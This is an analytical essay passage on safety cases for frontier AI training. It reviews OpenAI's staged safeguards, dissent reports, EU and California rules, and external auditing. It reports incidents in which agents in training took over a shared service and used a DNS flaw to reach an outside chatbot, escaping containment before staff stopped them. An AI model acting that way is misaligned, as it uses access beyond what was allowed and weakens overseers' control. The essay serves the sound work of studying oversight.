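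OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, moves the argument to an earlier stage by proposing that developers be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the documents should cover alignment training, containment and monitoring, and OpenAI must be ready to pause every affected run if a discovery, such as a new security flaw, could invalidate the argument. The pause rule would have been valuable in July, when OpenAI resumed its hacking tests days after agents had taken over a shared service.

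Alignment training, containment and monitoring are safeguards, so a team can show that each works as designed without asking which hazards it needs to stop. OpenAI's isolation of its agents had also passed tests. A team that arranged its case by hazard would start with a state such as "agents with hacking skills can reach outside computers" and ask which safeguards would still work if one failed.

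OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the safeguards that the company had introduced by then. A model goes from research to use by staff and then to public release, with a safety review before each move. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, explains that OpenAI relies on different safeguards at each stage:

- During research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring, because it does not yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Training runs have no internet connection.
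- When staff use a model for real work, it can reach the internet, the company's messages and its source code. OpenAI then depends more on alignment tests, monitoring and software that blocks dangerous requests.
- After public release, OpenAI also investigates suspicious users, including across several accounts. Outside organisations test the most capable models beforehand.

This is closer to hazard analysis than a single set of tests would be, because it takes into account that the same model poses different dangers in different places.

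An incident on 20 September shows that the process still needed work between detecting a problem and ordering a stop. An agent in training used a flaw in OpenAI's domain name system, which matches internet names to addresses, to send questions to an outside chatbot. 日本時事新聞 reports that the monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but about two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the job. OpenAI now has a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, which is an improvement, but nearly all of the delay came before anyone gave the order.

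eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes a remedy for slow decisions that OpenAI had already announced as part of its August changes. The rule halts a process if staff can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false. Either the rule did not yet cover the job in September or it did not work as described. A safety case that cites the rule should include evidence of how long staff take to check alerts.

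Feakins and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind also include safety cases in their policies. These policies differed in the 2025 wording quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans*. Anthropic promised an "affirmative case" that would identify the most relevant risks from models with misaligned goals and then explain how the company had reduced them. Its 2026 risk report has roughly this form. Google DeepMind's councils were to review a response plan when a model reached an alert threshold. Because this ties the review to a capability test, a danger with no threshold might never prompt a review.

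### What the rules require

Laws and voluntary commitments differ in whether a company has to look for risks or only test for those already on a list.

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) comes closest to requiring hazard analysis. Developers sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. It has separate commitments on identifying large-scale risks and on analysing them, and most of the testing falls under the second. Signatories must always consider four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They must also search for others through a structured process and write scenarios for each risk they identify. Before release, they must explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that explanation would no longer hold. This is effectively a safety case, though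 only for risks large enough to affect society as a whole.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less searching for hazards. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and must summarise their assessments when they release a model. The law defines catastrophic risk in much the same terms as OpenAI's framework, so a company can comply without looking for other kinds of harm. The law does cover risks from models that a company uses internally, and OpenAI accordingly applies its framework to some internal models that might get around human oversight.

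The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026, covers who does the checking. Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies will have to choose auditors a month before they know what the auditors should check. Auditors can look for gaps in a list of hazards if the standards require one, but if the standards require only certain tests, a company could pass its audit while still overlooking the same hazards as before.

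For protection against wrong prescription renewals, patients depend on medical regulators and on terms like those of the Utah pilots.

### One-sided evidence

Someone whose job is to argue that a system is safe tends to look for reasons to believe it. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has criticised safety cases partly for how they affect people's thinking, and would prefer developers to concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case does collect evidence about risks, from the start of development, and that treating one as a rubber stamp misuses the method. They are right, but this is not very reassuring, because the people who wrote the Nimrod's safety case worked in an industry with decades of experience and still assumed that the aircraft was safe.

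Bloomfield and Rushby have a better answer. They make the search for flaws part of the work and describe a safety case as "an instrument for wider challenge". In their version of the method, Assurance 2.0, reviewers look for "defeaters", or reasons the argument could be wrong, and the authors must answer each one or admit that it remains unresolved. A pharmacist reviewing the prescription company's case would ask how the second claim could be false even if every test result is correct. She might then realise that the test cases leave out notes that never arrived.

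OpenAI's guidelines include a similar step. Someone outside the team that wrote the safety argument must write a "dissent report" that looks for flaws in the argument and gives an independent estimate of the risk, and the team must respond. The head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and each of them can veto the run. Three vetoes are better than one, but they are not independent checks if all three people read the same documents and want the same model to succeed.

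Some AI researchers have gone further and suggested a separate "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that industry authorities, including Britain's Ministry of Defence, have already considered and rejected risk cases, which were originally designed to replace safety cases. The objection applies less to a dissent report, because its author responds to the safety case instead of replacing it.

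Dissent also depends on whether employees think it is safe to disagree. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had co-led its safety cases programme. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the dismissals left former colleagues afraid to speak. They dispute the allegations against them, and their letter gives only their side. But whatever the reasons for the dismissals, a researcher who fears being fired may well write a milder dissent report.

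The three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to place outside auditors inside the company. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced a pilot with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, with rules on conflicts of interest and settling disputes. An outside assessor has less to fear from OpenAI's managers than an employee does, but OpenAI still controls what the assessor can see.

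### Models that keep changing

OpenAI acknowledges that safety cases for AI are hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because complex new behaviour emerges at each level of ability. An argument that depends on what a model can't do may stop being sound within a few months.

Whoever writes a safety case can partly deal with this by noting which claims depend on the model. If the prescription company's supplier updates the model, the claim about access to records still holds, because it depends only on the database. But the company has to repeat the 3,000 tests, and the red team has to try again. A claim can also have an expiry condition. For example, OpenAI's monitoring works better when a model writes out its reasoning, and Korbak and colleagues warn that advanced models are getting harder to monitor. A case that relies on reading a model's reasoning should specify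 how much harder monitoring can get before the case no longer holds.

Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, recommend relying on the model as little as possible by treating it as an untrusted component and checking its output from outside, preferably with conventional software that engineers fully understand. This is good advice for the prescription company, whose access code and approved list work this way. It helps less with a general agent that writes software or does research, where Bloomfield and Rushby admit that correct behaviour is hard to specify or check. Their advice to "stop trying to align AI models" goes too far, because training makes harmful behaviour rarer, and so fewer harmful outputs will get past the outside checks.

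### The cost

A thorough safety case takes time that a company could spend on its product, and acting on one can take even more. eWeek describes OpenAI's August changes as a "substantial safety overhead". In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for about eleven days while it investigated the connection to the outside chatbot.

Spending more on a safety case does not guarantee a better one, as the Nimrod shows. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest judging how critical each decision is, since a critical system needs far more confidence than an everyday one. The prescription company could probably write its case for a hay fever spray on a page, but a month's work would be reasonable for a blood-pressure medicine that can stop a patient's heart.

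Much of that work can also be reused. When the company adds a fourth clinic, it can keep its check of the access code, but it has to find out how many referrals that clinic's doctors can handle before sending them any.
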